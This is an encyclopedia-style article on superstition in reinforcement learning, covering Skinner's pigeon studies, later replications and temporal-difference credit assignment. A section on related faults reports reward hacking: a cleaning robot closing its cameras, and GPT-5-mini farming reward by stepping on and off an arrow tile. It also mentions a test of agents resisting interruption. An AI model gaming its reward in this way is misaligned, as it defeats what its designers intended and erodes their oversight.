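# Superstition in Reinforcement Learning Agents

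## What superstition means for a learning agent

Superstition in reinforcement learning is a learned tendency to take an action because reward once followed it, although the action did not cause the reward. The term also covers avoiding an action because of a loss it did not cause. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical score for what happens next, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of that score. The word "superstition" came from animal psychology. In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), B. F. Skinner fed hungry pigeons at regular intervals, regardless of what they did, and most of them took up repetitive movements that had no effect on the food. The same problem arises for any program that learns from reward, because many things happen before a reward arrives and the learning rule has to divide the credit among them. Developers now use such rules to train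 game-playing programs and large language models, where a useless habit can waste time or do harm without lowering the score by which developers judge the system.

### A robot with its charger on a timer

In a simple example, a small robot is alone in a room where a wireless ceiling charger, run by a timer, tops up its battery at every tenth step, wherever the robot is and whatever it does. The robot is the agent, and the room and charger are part of its environment. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, which here might consist of the robot's position and battery level. It then picks an action: roll forward, spin on the spot or stand still. One step later the environment returns a reward, a number that in this case is 1 when a charge arrives and 0 otherwise. The charge is a response-independent reward, meaning that a clock or chance determines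 when it arrives, regardless of the agent's behaviour.

The agent's rule for choosing is its policy. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as a function π that assigns each action a probability in each state, so that a robot with a nearly flat battery might spin with probability 0.7 and stand still with probability 0.2. What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards still to come, usually with later rewards counting for less:

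G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward one step ahead, and the discount, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a charge three steps away adds 0.81 to the return. A value is the agent's estimate of the return that follows a state, or an action in a state. The agent learns these estimates from experience, so it sometimes has to try actions that currently look worse to find out what they bring. This is called exploration, and it reduces the agent's reward when those actions are as poor as they looked.

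A simple value update can produce a superstition. Suppose that the robot counts only the next reward (γ = 0), starts with a value of 0 for all three actions, and after each step moves the value of the action it took one tenth of the way towards the reward it received. For nine steps it tries various actions and receives no reward. On the tenth it happens to spin as the charger switches on, and the value of spinning rises to 0.1. If the robot always takes the action with the highest value, it will now spin at every step. Nine steps without reward lower the value to about 0.04, which is still above zero, and the next charge raises it to about 0.13. In the long run the value hovers around 0.1, which is correct because a charge follows spinning one time in ten. The robot's mistake is to rank spinning above standing still, which a charge would follow just as often. It doesn't correct this mistake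 because the value of standing still remains 0, so it never tries standing still again.

### Replacing the action

We can test whether the spinning is superstitious by making the robot stand still whenever it would have spun, leaving the timer and everything else unchanged, and counting the charges. If the count does not fall, the spinning was not helping to produce them. Skinner was making this comparison when he wrote that the food "would appear as often if the pigeon did nothing", and he immediately corrected "nothing" to "something else". The correction matters for programs too, because an agent that must choose at every step always does something, so the test compares one action with a particular substitute. Spinning may be no more useful than standing still but much more useful than rolling down a flight of stairs, so the result can depend on which substitute is used.

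A useless action can pass the test without being a superstition. The robot might spin because of a faulty wheel, for example. The definition also requires that past reward account for the habit, which is harder to establish, even in animals. Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022), in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, argue that much of what pigeons do when food arrives on a timer is probably species-typical foraging rather than behavior created by accidental reward. The definition also excludes habits that once worked. If a robot learned to dock at a charging station and keeps docking after someone disconnects the station, its habit is out of date but not superstitious, because docking did produce the original rewards.

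Psychologists put a number on the comparison and call it the contingency, or ΔP:

contingency = P(reward | action) − P(reward | no action)

Contingency is the probability of reward when the agent takes the action minus the probability when it does not. According to *Context and Time in Causal Learning*, it runs from +1, where the action reliably produces the outcome, to −1, where the action prevents it. *Causal illusion in the core of pseudoscientific beliefs* reviews an experiment by Griffiths and colleagues in which volunteers pressed a switch and judged how far a light bulb depended on it. The bulb lit about 60 per cent of the time whether they pressed or not, so the contingency was 0.60 − 0.60 = 0. If the bulb had lit only 20 per cent of the time without a press, the contingency would have been 0.40, and pressing would have been sensible.

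Contiguity is closeness in time between an action and a reward, whether or not one caused the other. If a volunteer presses half a second before the bulb lights, the press and the light are contiguous even when the contingency is zero. The older literature can mislead because Skinner's phrase "contingent upon a response" may mean only that the reward follows the response. The standard measure of contingency is now the probability of reward given the action minus the probability of reward without it. Experimenters lower this difference by adding free rewards, as in *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation*. Free rewards raise the probability of reward without the action but don't change how closely the action's own rewards follow it.

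The formula can give a misleading result if the robot learns the timer's rhythm and spins only at every tenth step. In its log, a charge then follows every spin and never follows anything else, so the contingency is 1, the highest possible value, even though spinning has no effect on the charger. Skinner noticed a milder form of this problem. A clock that delivers food every 15 seconds in effect rewards whatever pigeons usually do 15 seconds after a meal. The formula measures cause only if someone other than the agent decides when the action occurs.

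A learning agent can acquire a habit at zero contingency (ΔP = 0) because a single update can strengthen an action even when the average update is zero. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (Cesarano, 2026) derives the average change in preference for an action in an actor-critic, a common design in which one component estimates values and another chooses actions. This change is a product whose factors include ΔP and a term that shrinks as the delay between action and reward grows. When ΔP is zero, the average change is therefore zero, however short the delay. This result assumes that the value estimates already reflect how often reward comes anyway. On a single occasion, the change depends on how far the reward exceeded expectation and how recently the agent acted. If a robot spins just before its first charge and does not yet expect one, the full reward counts as unexpected and strengthens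 its preference for spinning.

### What "belief" means here

It is natural to say that the robot believes spinning brings the charge. In people, a superstition is primarily a belief, as *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism* argues, and a person can hold it without acting on it. Experiments also find differences in belief without matching differences in behaviour. According to *Aberrant Salience Across Levels of Processing in Positive and Negative Schizotypy*, people with strong magical thinking performed about as many useless actions in a reward task as others, but they tested fewer hypotheses and believed more firmly in links they had never checked.

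The robot's "belief" is shorthand for a learned value (0.1 for spinning, 0 for standing still) or for the probability that its policy gives an action. Neither requires a theory of how chargers work. The robot has no conviction to measure apart from these numbers and its behaviour. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, observes that neural networks are trained through many small adjustments to parameters, which do not look like a chain of symbolic inferences. Skinner likewise wrote only that the bird behaves "as if" there were a causal relation.

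### Faults that resemble superstition

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in a way the designers did not intend. For example, a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess can close its cameras. Amodei and colleagues gave this example in 2016, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) repeats it. The reward would fall if the cameras stayed open, so closing them works by the only measure the learning rule uses.

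A less obvious case comes from *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026), which tested language models on Boat Race, a small grid puzzle in which arrow tiles mark out a circuit and give reward. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with no training on the puzzle, repeatedly stepped on and off one arrow tile. This looks as pointless as a robot spinning under a timer, but each step onto the tile caused the reward that followed, so the behavior was a reward hack rather than a superstition. A hack doesn't have to earn the most reward available. GPT-5-mini averaged 9.43 points of visible reward, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking, an Alibaba model that followed the circuit as intended, averaged 24.07.

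Reward hacking also depends on a gap between the reward the designers wrote down and the result they wanted. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) gives a definition from Skalse and colleagues, who call a stand-in reward "unhackable" if increasing its expected total can never decrease the expected total of the true reward. Superstition doesn't require this gap. The robot under the timer spins even though its reward measures precisely what its designers want, which is a charged battery.

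A single project can be at risk of both faults. *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (2020) describes agents for a team sport on skates. When developers added a small reward for skating on the wall, the agents skated there instead of playing the match, which did raise their reward. The agents also received a share of every reward their team-mates earned and a penalty for every reward their opponents earned, so an agent could be rewarded or penalised for whatever it was doing when another player scored. The developers therefore judged the agents susceptible to superstition.

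Goal misgeneralisation is a different failure, in which a competent policy pursues the wrong goal once conditions change. If the robot's timer is replaced with a charging pad that stays under the window throughout training, the robot becomes very good at reaching the window. When the pad is moved to the door, the robot still steers skilfully around the furniture to the window. Unlike a superstitious action, which never helped produce the reward, going to the window did produce the charge during training, and blocking it then would have reduced the reward.

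In causal confusion, a policy relies on an input that merely accompanies the cause. Suppose the pad has power only at certain hours, and the robot can tell when from a voltage reading. A wall lamp on the same circuit lights up at the same times. A robot that learns to watch the lamp will do well until somebody fits a lamp that is always on, and then it will drive to the pad when the power is off. Driving to a powered pad is still the right action, but the robot is responding to the wrong signal. In superstition, by contrast, the action itself has no effect on the reward. One agent can have both faults. For example, it might spin under the timer, but only when the lamp is lit.

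### What a superstition costs

Some superstitions are harmless, as when the robot spins while it waits, with power to spare and nothing better to do. Others are wasteful. *"Superstition" in the Network* (Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) describes a game-playing agent that delayed its next investment by waiting in a far corner for a payment that would have come anyway. A superstition becomes dangerous when the unnecessary action has harmful side effects. If the robot's first charge had arrived while it stood at the top of the stairs, it might return there every time, and learning would work against the habit only if the reward included a penalty for falling.

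In avoidant superstition, the agent avoids a harmless action because a loss once happened to follow it. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) describes a case that comes close to this. A game-playing agent's values predicted heavy damage to friendly forces even for many actions that attacked enemies. The paper traces this "paranoia" to SARSA, a learning rule that updates its values while the agent is still exploring. Presumably some of the damage came from later exploratory moves. Such exaggerated predictions could lead an agent to avoid a harmless attack, but they do not prove that this one did.

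Readiness to see causes is not a defect in itself. As *Individuals Who Believe in the Paranormal Expose Themselves to Biased Information* points out, someone who flees from a harmless branch wastes a little energy, while someone who mistakes a snake for a branch may die. *The evolution of superstitious and superstition-like behaviour* (Foster and Kokko, 2008) models the conditions under which natural selection favours treating two events as cause and effect. A learning agent faces a similar trade-off, because demanding proof before crediting any action would also make it slow to learn the actions that work.

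A score that counts only results can miss all of these habits. If the robot is judged by charges per hour, it scores the same whether it spins idly, drains its battery by circling the room, teeters at the top of the stairs, refuses to roll forward, or stands still, because the timer determines the number of charges. Where reward does depend on the action the robot avoids, the score will be lower, but a low score looks like ordinary lack of skill. High scores can also mislead. In another of the puzzles that Çağatan and Zhao used, which tests whether an agent resists interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27 on a scale that tops out at about 40. Its moves and written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect and walked into it.

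## Pigeons fed by a clock, 1948 to 1988

Skinner kept eight pigeons hungry, at 75 per cent of their well-fed weight, and put them in a cage for a few minutes a day. A timer swung a food hopper into reach for five seconds at regular intervals, whatever the bird was doing. Most of the behaviour he described came from birds that were offered food every 15 seconds.

Six of the eight birds developed movements so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting them. One bird turned counter-clockwise two or three times between feedings. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums, and one made pecking movements towards the floor without touching it. Skinner had not seen any of these movements to any noticeable degree before the feedings began. Most birds repeated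 their movement five or six times in 15 seconds, and all but the turning bird nearly always made it in the same part of the cage.

### The feedback loop

Skinner explained these rituals as the result of a feedback loop. A bird happens to be turning when the hopper appears. Food makes a hungry animal more likely to repeat what it has just done, so the bird turns more often. The next feeding is then more likely to arrive during a turn, which would strengthen the habit again. Many turns bring no food, and some feedings arrive while the bird is doing something else, but on balance the habit grows.

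Suppose a bird spends a tenth of its time turning, so about one feeding in ten arrives during a turn. If a single coincidence raises its turning to three tenths of its time, about three feedings in ten will arrive during a turn. The contingency between turning and food is still zero, because the hopper appears whether or not the bird turns. But Skinner thought coincidence was enough for conditioning, which he took to depend only on the order of response and reward and their closeness in time.

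If he was right, different birds should develop different rituals, because the first feedings follow whatever movement each bird happens to be making. A bird that loses its ritual may also acquire a new one when the feedings resume.

Accidental rewards must strengthen a habit faster than extinction, the weakening of a habit when reward no longer follows it, so the interval between feedings matters. Two seconds after the hopper withdraws, a pigeon is usually still beside it and facing much the same way, but after ten seconds it might be anywhere in the cage. A short interval therefore makes two feedings in a row more likely to follow the same movement, and it leaves less time for unrewarded movements. Skinner found 15 seconds very effective and one minute much less so. Once a ritual was established, however, he could lengthen the interval, and one bird kept responding at a high rate when food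 came only every two minutes.

Skinner followed another bird for many hours with one minute between feedings. Its ritual began as a sharp movement of the head to the left. The movement grew until the whole body turned, and eventually the bird was hopping from its right foot to its left. Skinner stood it on a large drum that closed an electrical contact at each step. The record looked like that of a pigeon whose actions do produce food once a minute. After eating, the bird paused for 10 to 20 seconds and then hopped rapidly until the next feeding.

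When Skinner switched off the timer, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it almost stopped. He restarted the feedings and the hopping came back. He then extinguished the hopping again and restarted the feedings, but this time the bird began walking about the cage and never returned to hopping. This change fits the loop of accidental reinforcement, since the timer delivered food whether the bird hopped or walked.

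Skinner's evidence was thin. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, notes that Skinner did not report the number of sessions, how he identified the movements, or how close each movement came to the food. Ingvarsson and Fernandez add that his only quantitative record came from the hopping bird. Other laboratories soon repeated the basic observation, and the explanation seemed so plausible that few people looked more closely.

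In 1957 Skinner and W. H. Morse extended his explanation of the pigeons' rituals to signals. *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?* (Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe, 2023) summarises their work. Skinner and Morse changed the colour of a light without changing how often food came, and the pigeons' rate of responding changed with the colour. They proposed that a colour that had happened to coincide with food, or with a period without it, went on affecting the birds afterwards. Skinner republished his explanation of the rituals in the same words in 1961.

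### Three real rewards and fifty sessions of free food

Neuringer (1970), in *Superstitious key pecking after three peck-produced reinforcements*, tested how few rewards earned by pecking would start a lasting habit. His pigeons had never taken part in an experiment. Their first three pecks at a response key, a small disc on the wall, each produced grain. For about 50 more sessions, grain arrived on various schedules regardless of what the birds did, and they kept pecking the key throughout. Neuringer concluded that superstitions are commonplace in pigeons. FORRT's *Superstitious Key Pecking After Three Peck-Produced Reinforcements*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one repeat of the experiment, in which Gleeson and colleagues (1989) found the same result.

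The habit began with three pecks that produced food, so it was not a superstition at first. It became one if the later feedings, which pecking did not cause, kept it going. Three rewards alone seem too few to sustain 50 sessions of pecking, so chance pairing with the free grain is a natural explanation.

Pavlovian conditioning offers a rival explanation. In this kind of learning, an animal comes to respond to a signal that regularly precedes food, as Pavlov's dogs salivated at signals for a meal. Pigeons respond by pecking. According to *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, when Brown and Jenkins lit a key shortly before delivering grain, nearly all their pigeons pecked the key within 160 trials, although the grain came whether they pecked or not. Williams and Williams found in 1969 that pigeons keep pecking a lit key even when each peck cancels the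 food. A pigeon may therefore peck a key because its light has become a signal for grain, without any accidental reward. Ingvarsson and Fernandez count Neuringer's experiment among several that used coloured or flashing lights without the controls needed to separate the two explanations.

Other experimenters trained pigeons for longer before making the food free, and reviewers have read their results in opposite ways. Eldridge, Pear and colleagues (1988), in *Effects of prior response-contingent reinforcement on superstitious behavior*, describe the typical finding as a habit that survives at a reduced level, a result earlier researchers had taken as support for Skinner. Ingvarsson and Fernandez stress that pecking declined, often almost to zero. Both descriptions can be true of the same birds, but a partial decline fits neither a self-sustaining loop, which should not weaken, nor a habit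 with no support, which should disappear.

### What the birds did second by second

Skinner had mostly described which movements became frequent. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, also recorded when the movements occurred. Four pigeons received free food on two schedules, one with a feeding every 12 seconds and the other with irregular gaps that averaged about eight seconds. Each session had 64 feedings, and each bird spent 26 to 111 daily sessions on each schedule. Simmelhag watched every session and pressed a button to record which of 16 listed activities the bird was doing, such as preening, flapping its wings or turning in quarter circles.

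Each bird settled into a few fixed sequences of behavior. Soon after eating, it went through what Staddon and Simmelhag called interim activities, such as turning, flapping, pecking at the floor or sidling along the wall. These varied from bird to bird. Later in the interval it switched to a terminal response, which it kept up until the food came. On the 12-second schedule, the switch came six to eight seconds after the last feeding. The terminal response was much the same in all four birds, which eventually pecked at the wall that held the feeder.

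Interim activities rarely coincided with food, which is hard to reconcile with Skinner's account. A feeding cannot strengthen turning by arriving during a turn if the bird stopped turning several seconds earlier. Staddon and Simmelhag compared these activities to the excessive drinking of rats that are fed at intervals with water available. The rats drink just after eating, when more food is unlikely. Some of the rituals that Skinner saw may have been interim activities, especially as these can be more striking than terminal ones early in training. An exception was his hopping bird, which hopped faster as the next feeding approached.

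The terminal response closely followed the chance of food. The irregular timetable included gaps of up to 13 seconds and one of 21 seconds, but none in between, so a bird that had waited more than 13 seconds would get no food until 21. Two of the four birds pecked less during part of this stretch, and one of them briefly went back to turning. The birds had evidently learned when food was likely, even though they could not affect when it came.

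The most damaging result came from the first weeks of training. Three of the four birds began by keeping their heads in the feeder opening, so food usually arrived while they were doing this. Steele reports that one of them, Bird 49, had its head in the feeder for more than 90 per cent of the last two seconds before food throughout its first seven sessions. The posture therefore coincided with food roughly 400 times. In the eighth session the bird abruptly began pecking the wall instead, and it kept doing so for the remaining weeks on that timetable.

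If closeness to food decided which movement grew, Bird 49 should have kept its head in the feeder. Pecking at the wall had never before coincided with food, because the bird had not done it in any earlier session. The pecking then appeared at almost full strength, without the gradual build-up that the loop requires. Coincidence might explain the switch in one bird, but all four ended up with the same movement.

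Staddon and Simmelhag thought that Pavlov's principle of stimulus substitution explained most of this. Food makes a pigeon peck, and on a regular timetable the passage of time signals food, so the bird starts to peck as the time approaches. They did not think the explanation was complete. It doesn't explain why the birds pecked at the wall rather than into the feeder, and one bird kept its head in the feeder through 26 sessions on the irregular timetable and started pecking only after the timetable changed. Other experimenters had got pigeons to peck a key by pairing it with relief from electric shock, though such relief does not normally make a pigeon peck.

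More broadly, Staddon and Simmelhag proposed separating the origin of behaviour from the effect of reward on it. They compared learning with evolution, in which selection can only work on the variants that arise. In their account, a pigeon's species, past and surroundings determine which movements it produces when food is due, and reward removes some of them. In Skinner's theory, by contrast, an animal produces movements unpredictably and reward strengthens whichever one it happens to follow.

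Staddon and Simmelhag also tested pigeons that had to peck for their food. They moved two of the four birds to a schedule that required a peck on a key after 12 seconds, and trained two new birds only on this schedule. The patterns of behavior were similar to those seen with free food. The researchers suggested that the requirement may mainly determine where a pigeon pecks, and have little effect on how or how often it pecks. If so, steady pecking before a meal is poor evidence that reward has taught the bird to peck, whether the reward was earned or accidental.

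### The same ritual in nearly every bird

Fourteen years later, Timberlake and Lucas, in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior* (1985), reported nine experiments that challenged both explanations. They used a larger cage, so the birds had room to move away from the feeder, and usually fed them every 15 seconds for 20 days. Observers recorded each bird's behavior every three seconds.

The first four birds behaved almost identically. After eating, they often circled away from the feeder and returned to the wall it was on. There they bobbed their heads, swung their necks like pendulums, stepped from side to side, scratched, and bumped the wall with their breasts, but none pecked it. This behavior began within the first two sessions.

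Several of these movements are on Skinner's list. Timberlake and Lucas suggested that he had seen parts of one common pattern and recorded whichever part was most pronounced in each bird. Some birds scratched more and others swung their necks more, but most birds showed most of the parts. Timberlake and Lucas also thought Skinner had probably watched the birds early in training, when their behaviour may have been more varied, but they admitted they had no strong evidence for this.

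Under the feedback loop, a movement that is already frequent when free feeding begins should have a head start, because more feedings will coincide with it. To test this, Timberlake and Lucas used real rewards to train two new birds to peck the wall and two to turn in circles, then made the food free. The trained movements declined rapidly, and the familiar behaviour at the feeder wall took over. In another experiment, they repeated the procedure Skinner had used with the hopping bird, giving four pigeons 12 sessions without food, until they stood nearly motionless, and then free food again. All four returned to the behaviour at the wall instead of finding a new ritual.

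When Timberlake and Lucas delivered food as soon as a bird had stayed beside the feeder for three seconds, the birds did not consistently spend more time there. If accidental reward had been maintaining this behaviour, dependable reward should have increased it. One bird, however, already spent so much time there that it could hardly have spent more.

The most telling experiment removed accidental reward. Timberlake and Lucas withheld the next feeding whenever a bird was close to the feeder during the interval, except in the first three seconds, which gave it time to leave. Food could therefore never arrive while the bird was bobbing and stepping beside the feeder. All four birds still developed a strong tendency to bob and step there, and lost feedings as a result. One soon switched to standing almost motionless further along the wall. Two others gradually switched to circling and to bobbing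 towards the middle of the cage, and the fourth persisted. The penalty changed what most of the birds did, but only from one common pigeon movement to another.

The absence of pecking was a problem for stimulus substitution, which predicts that birds expecting grain will peck. Timberlake and Lucas had used White Carneaux pigeons, so they tried four White Kings, and one of these pecked persistently. They also ran four more Carneaux for 50 sessions, after which two were pecking in about a fifth of the observations. Length of training may account for part of the disagreement with Staddon and Simmelhag, because two of Staddon and Simmelhag's four birds began to peck the wall only after more than 20 sessions of free food. Breed does not explain the disagreement, since those four birds were also White Carneaux. Pecking was still a minor part of what most of Timberlake and Lucas's birds did before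 food.

Timberlake and Lucas concluded that frequent feeding triggers existing patterns of food-seeking behaviour typical of the species. In their last experiment they moved the feeder from the wall to the middle of the floor, a more natural place for a bird that feeds on the ground. Two of the four pigeons spent most of the interval walking around the feeder with their heads towards the floor, as pigeons do when they look for scattered grain. A third still spent most of its time stepping and bobbing at a side wall, and the fourth did some of each. The purpose of the behaviour at the wall is less clear. Timberlake and Lucas noticed that it resembled the begging of young pigeons but left the question open.

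A comparison between species supports their view. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe a later experiment by Fernandez and Timberlake in which ring-necked doves, close relatives of pigeons, behaved much as pigeons do when given free food. Chickens on the same feeding schedules almost exclusively scratched and pecked the floor, which is how their wild counterparts forage. If the movements had been a matter of chance, they should not have differed so consistently by species.

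### A trained habit under free food

Timberlake and Lucas had found that, after training, birds that had learned to turn continued to move about more than birds that had learned to peck. But nobody had recorded what these birds did with free food before training, so it was hard to tell how much of the difference the training had caused. Eldridge and colleagues recorded three pigeons with free food before as well as after training, using two cameras that tracked the position of each bird's head 30 times a second.

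They first gave free food every 15 seconds for 10 to 13 sessions, and all three birds developed repetitive movements at the feeder wall, much like those Timberlake and Lucas had seen. They then trained a response that none of the birds had made before. To get food, a bird had to go to the rear of the cage and raise its head into an invisible, computer-defined sphere three centimetres across. Once the birds were doing this reliably on a 15-second schedule, they made the food free again for 20 to 33 sessions.

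At first the birds alternated between spells of visiting the target and moving about at the feeder wall. Two of them then settled into a regular sequence, setting off towards the target after eating and returning to the feeder wall several seconds before the next meal. The third bird did this less consistently. Its trips had almost disappeared by the eighteenth session of free food, then partly recovered over the next nine.

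Eldridge and colleagues explained this as a chain. A trip towards the target was followed by the behaviour at the wall, which was followed by food. In an ordinary trained chain, only the last action brings the reward directly, but the reward also maintains the earlier ones. Free food might maintain a useless first step in the same way, if the bird keeps following that step with a behaviour that comes just before the food.

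A bird also had a practical reason to be near the feeder when food was due. The hopper stayed up for only five seconds, so a bird beside it could start eating sooner and get more. Standing there was therefore useful, not superstitious, although bobbing and swinging the neck did nothing. The effects of the old training appeared just after a meal, when it made no difference where the bird went.

When the food stopped altogether, the two habits stopped occurring together and then ceased, in the first session for one bird and in later ones for the others. The trips had lasted through at least 20 sessions of free food, but this final phase took only three to seven sessions. The free food probably helped to keep the trips going, but perhaps not through chance pairing. Hungry pigeons move about after small meals anyway, and the training might only have changed where they went. The experiment cannot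 settle this, because it had only three birds and no comparison group that lost its food straight after training.

### Whether pigeons can tell what they caused

Skinner's account seems to imply that pigeons are poor judges of cause. The psychologist Peter Killeen described this as a "gross breakdown in an organism's ability to detect causality", and in 1978 he tested whether the breakdown was real. In his procedure, as Gomes-Ng and colleagues describe it, a pigeon pecked at a lit key, which sometimes went out because of a peck and sometimes went out by itself. Two side keys then lit up. Food could follow a peck at the right-hand key if the pigeon had turned the light off, or a peck at the left-hand key if the light had gone out by itself. The pigeons chose correctly in 80 to 90 per cent of trials.

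The pigeons were more likely to wrongly "claim" the outcome if they had pecked just before it, and they favoured whichever answer earned the larger reward. Killeen argued from this that a bird can tell it did not cause an outcome and still behave as though it did, because circumstances bias it towards acting that way, much as a gambler who knows the odds might still blow on the dice if doing so does no harm.

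Gomes-Ng and colleagues repeated the test with six pigeons and three kinds of outcome. The birds were most accurate when a light went out, less accurate when the cage went dark for three seconds, and least accurate when food arrived. Extra training did not remove these differences. The birds had no general bias toward answering that they had caused the outcome. They gave that answer too often only when it was on the side they already preferred.

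These results suggest that pigeons can sometimes distinguish their own effects from coincidence. The evidence is weaker for Skinner's birds, because they received food, the outcome that pigeons judged least accurately. Gomes-Ng and colleagues raise the possibility that eating interferes with a bird's memory of what it was doing beforehand.

### The current verdict

Ingvarsson and Fernandez reject Skinner's explanation partly because pigeons generally stop pecking a key when pecking no longer matters. When researchers record many kinds of movement, they also find that the birds' rituals are too alike to have arisen by chance. Ingvarsson and Fernandez note that Skinner readily acknowledged that natural selection influences what an animal does and can learn, so the disagreement is over how much of the pigeons' behaviour it explains.

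Ingvarsson and Fernandez add evidence from therapy, where practitioners give free rewards on a timer to reduce problem behaviour such as self-injury. A practitioner might offer attention every so often to someone who hurts herself to get it. If free rewards readily strengthened whatever came before them, this should often maintain the self-injury or create new rituals. A statistical review of such cases instead found a large reduction in problem behaviour, and they know of no applied study in which a patient developed a superstitious ritual under this treatment. They accept that accidental strengthening is possible and may have appeared in a few studies, but regard it as rare and short-lived. However, researchers usually record only a few kinds of behaviour, so they could overlook a harmless new habit.

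The evidence therefore counts against Skinner's idea that the ritual is determined by chance. The birds in the larger cage behaved too much alike, and they developed their ritual even when it lost them food. His claim that reward can maintain an action it does not depend on is better supported. Neuringer's pigeons pecked for about 50 sessions, and the pigeons of Eldridge and colleagues kept visiting a spot that had become useless. The visits are stronger evidence, despite the small number of birds, because hungry pigeons naturally peck but have no natural tendency to raise their heads into an invisible sphere.

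The pigeons' inherited feeding behaviour made the effect of chance reinforcement hard to isolate. A reinforcement learning program that starts by choosing its actions at random has no inherited behaviour. If it settles on a useless action when a timer delivers its rewards, the cause must be its early rewards and the rule that assigns credit for them.

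## Credit given to the most recent action, 1961 onward

In 1961, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, described the problem that a rule for crediting actions has to solve. A chess program gets the result of a game only at the end, after making a vast number of decisions. Minsky asked how the program could divide the credit for a win among those decisions, and called this the credit-assignment problem. The simplest method is to divide the credit equally, so each of a million decisions gets a millionth. Minsky thought this worked only when the decisions were largely independent, which limited machines that used it to easy problems.

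Minsky's example of failure was Friedberg's program, which tried to write other programs. It generated 64 instructions at random, ran them and checked the result. After a success, it made each instruction more likely to appear in the same position again, including any that had contributed nothing. The method solved some extremely simple problems but took roughly 1,000 times as long as pure chance would have. Minsky blamed credit assignment, because an instruction usually helps only in combination with others.

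Minsky favoured breaking a task into smaller goals and rewarding each one, but this requires knowing what those goals are. Without that knowledge, timing can help identify which actions led to a reward, since effects often follow soon after their causes. Minsky's definition of reinforcement relied on timing, because it restricted a reward's effect to recent behaviour. *Demystifying the Recency Heuristic in Temporal-Difference Learning* (Daley, Machado and White, 2024) uses the term "recency heuristic" for the assumption that the closer in time something happened to a reward, the more the reward should reinforce it.

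### Learning from changes in prediction

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist, wrote his doctoral dissertation on the problem, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984). In *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988), he set out a general method and gave the first proofs that it works in certain cases. His example was a weather forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. On Monday she gives rain a 50 per cent chance, and on Tuesday 75 per cent. A conventional learning program would wait until Saturday and then compare every forecast with the weather. Sutton's method raises the prediction for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is made, because the later forecast draws on more information.

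Arthur Samuel's checkers program had used the same trick in 1959, adjusting its evaluation of one position in the light of the next. Sutton called the approach temporal-difference learning. In reinforcement learning, it starts from a prediction error, written δ (delta):

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the state the agent just left and s′ is the state it reached. V(s) and V(s′) are the agent's current values for those states, r is the reward it received on the way, and γ is the discount factor. The error is positive when the reward and the new state together are better than the agent predicted, and negative when they are worse.

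The agent must also decide which earlier actions to credit with the error. For this it keeps an eligibility trace, a number e(a) for each action a. All traces start at zero. At every step, the agent first shrinks them and then adds 1 to the trace of the action it has just taken:

e(a) ← γλe(a), plus 1 if the agent has just taken action a

The trace decay, λ (lambda), is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. When the prediction error arrives, the agent changes its preference for each action, p(a), in proportion to that action's trace:

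p(a) ← p(a) + αδe(a)

The learning rate, α (alpha), sets the size of the change. The agent can update its state values in the same way, with a trace for each state. Sutton's 1988 version, TD(λ), predicts a single final outcome without discounting, so its traces fade by λ alone.

Sutton acknowledged that other ways of fading credit over time might suit some applications better. An important advantage of his formula was that a program could compute it as it went along, storing only one running number for each action instead of a record of everything it had done. The exact way credit fades in his formula therefore reflects convenience as well as any theory of how causes work.

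### A spin just before the charge

Suppose the robot's charger now works from a wall button instead of a timer. Each episode lasts four steps. If the robot presses the button at the first step, a charge worth 1 arrives after the fourth. Otherwise no charge arrives. At the second step the robot rolls forward, at the third it reverses, and at the fourth it either spins or stands still, but none of these later moves affects the charge.

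If the discount is 0.9 and the trace decay is 0.8, each trace is multiplied by 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 at every step. In the first successful episode, the robot presses the button, rolls forward, reverses and spins. When the charge arrives, the trace is 1 for the spin, 0.72 for reversing, 0.72² ≈ 0.52 for rolling forward and 0.72³ ≈ 0.37 for the button press. All the robot's values are still zero, so the prediction error is 1. The useless spin gets a credit of 1, while the button press, which caused the charge, gets 0.37.

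Further episodes can correct this if the robot varies what it does. Suppose it presses the button in half of its episodes and, independently, spins in half, and that it cannot see whether it has pressed the button. Its value for the last step settles at 0.5, because a charge follows half the time. A charge then produces an error of +0.5, and a missing charge an error of −0.5. The errors at earlier steps are zero, because the robot sees nothing that changes its prediction.

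Spinning is followed by a charge half the time, so its gains and losses of 0.5 cancel out on average. Pressing the button, the true cause, is always followed by a charge, so it gains a smaller amount every time (0.5 × 0.37 ≈ 0.19).

This correction takes many episodes. With a learning rate of 0.1, ten such episodes raise the preference for the button by about 0.09, while chance typically moves the preference for spinning up or down by about 0.11, so the robot could easily end up preferring spinning to the button. After 100 episodes, the preference for the button has risen by about 0.93, and the typical drift for spinning is only about 0.35. These figures assume the robot keeps choosing at random. If it starts to act on its preferences, a few charges that happen to follow spins will make it spin more often, as in Skinner's feedback loop, and leave it fewer episodes without a spin for comparison.

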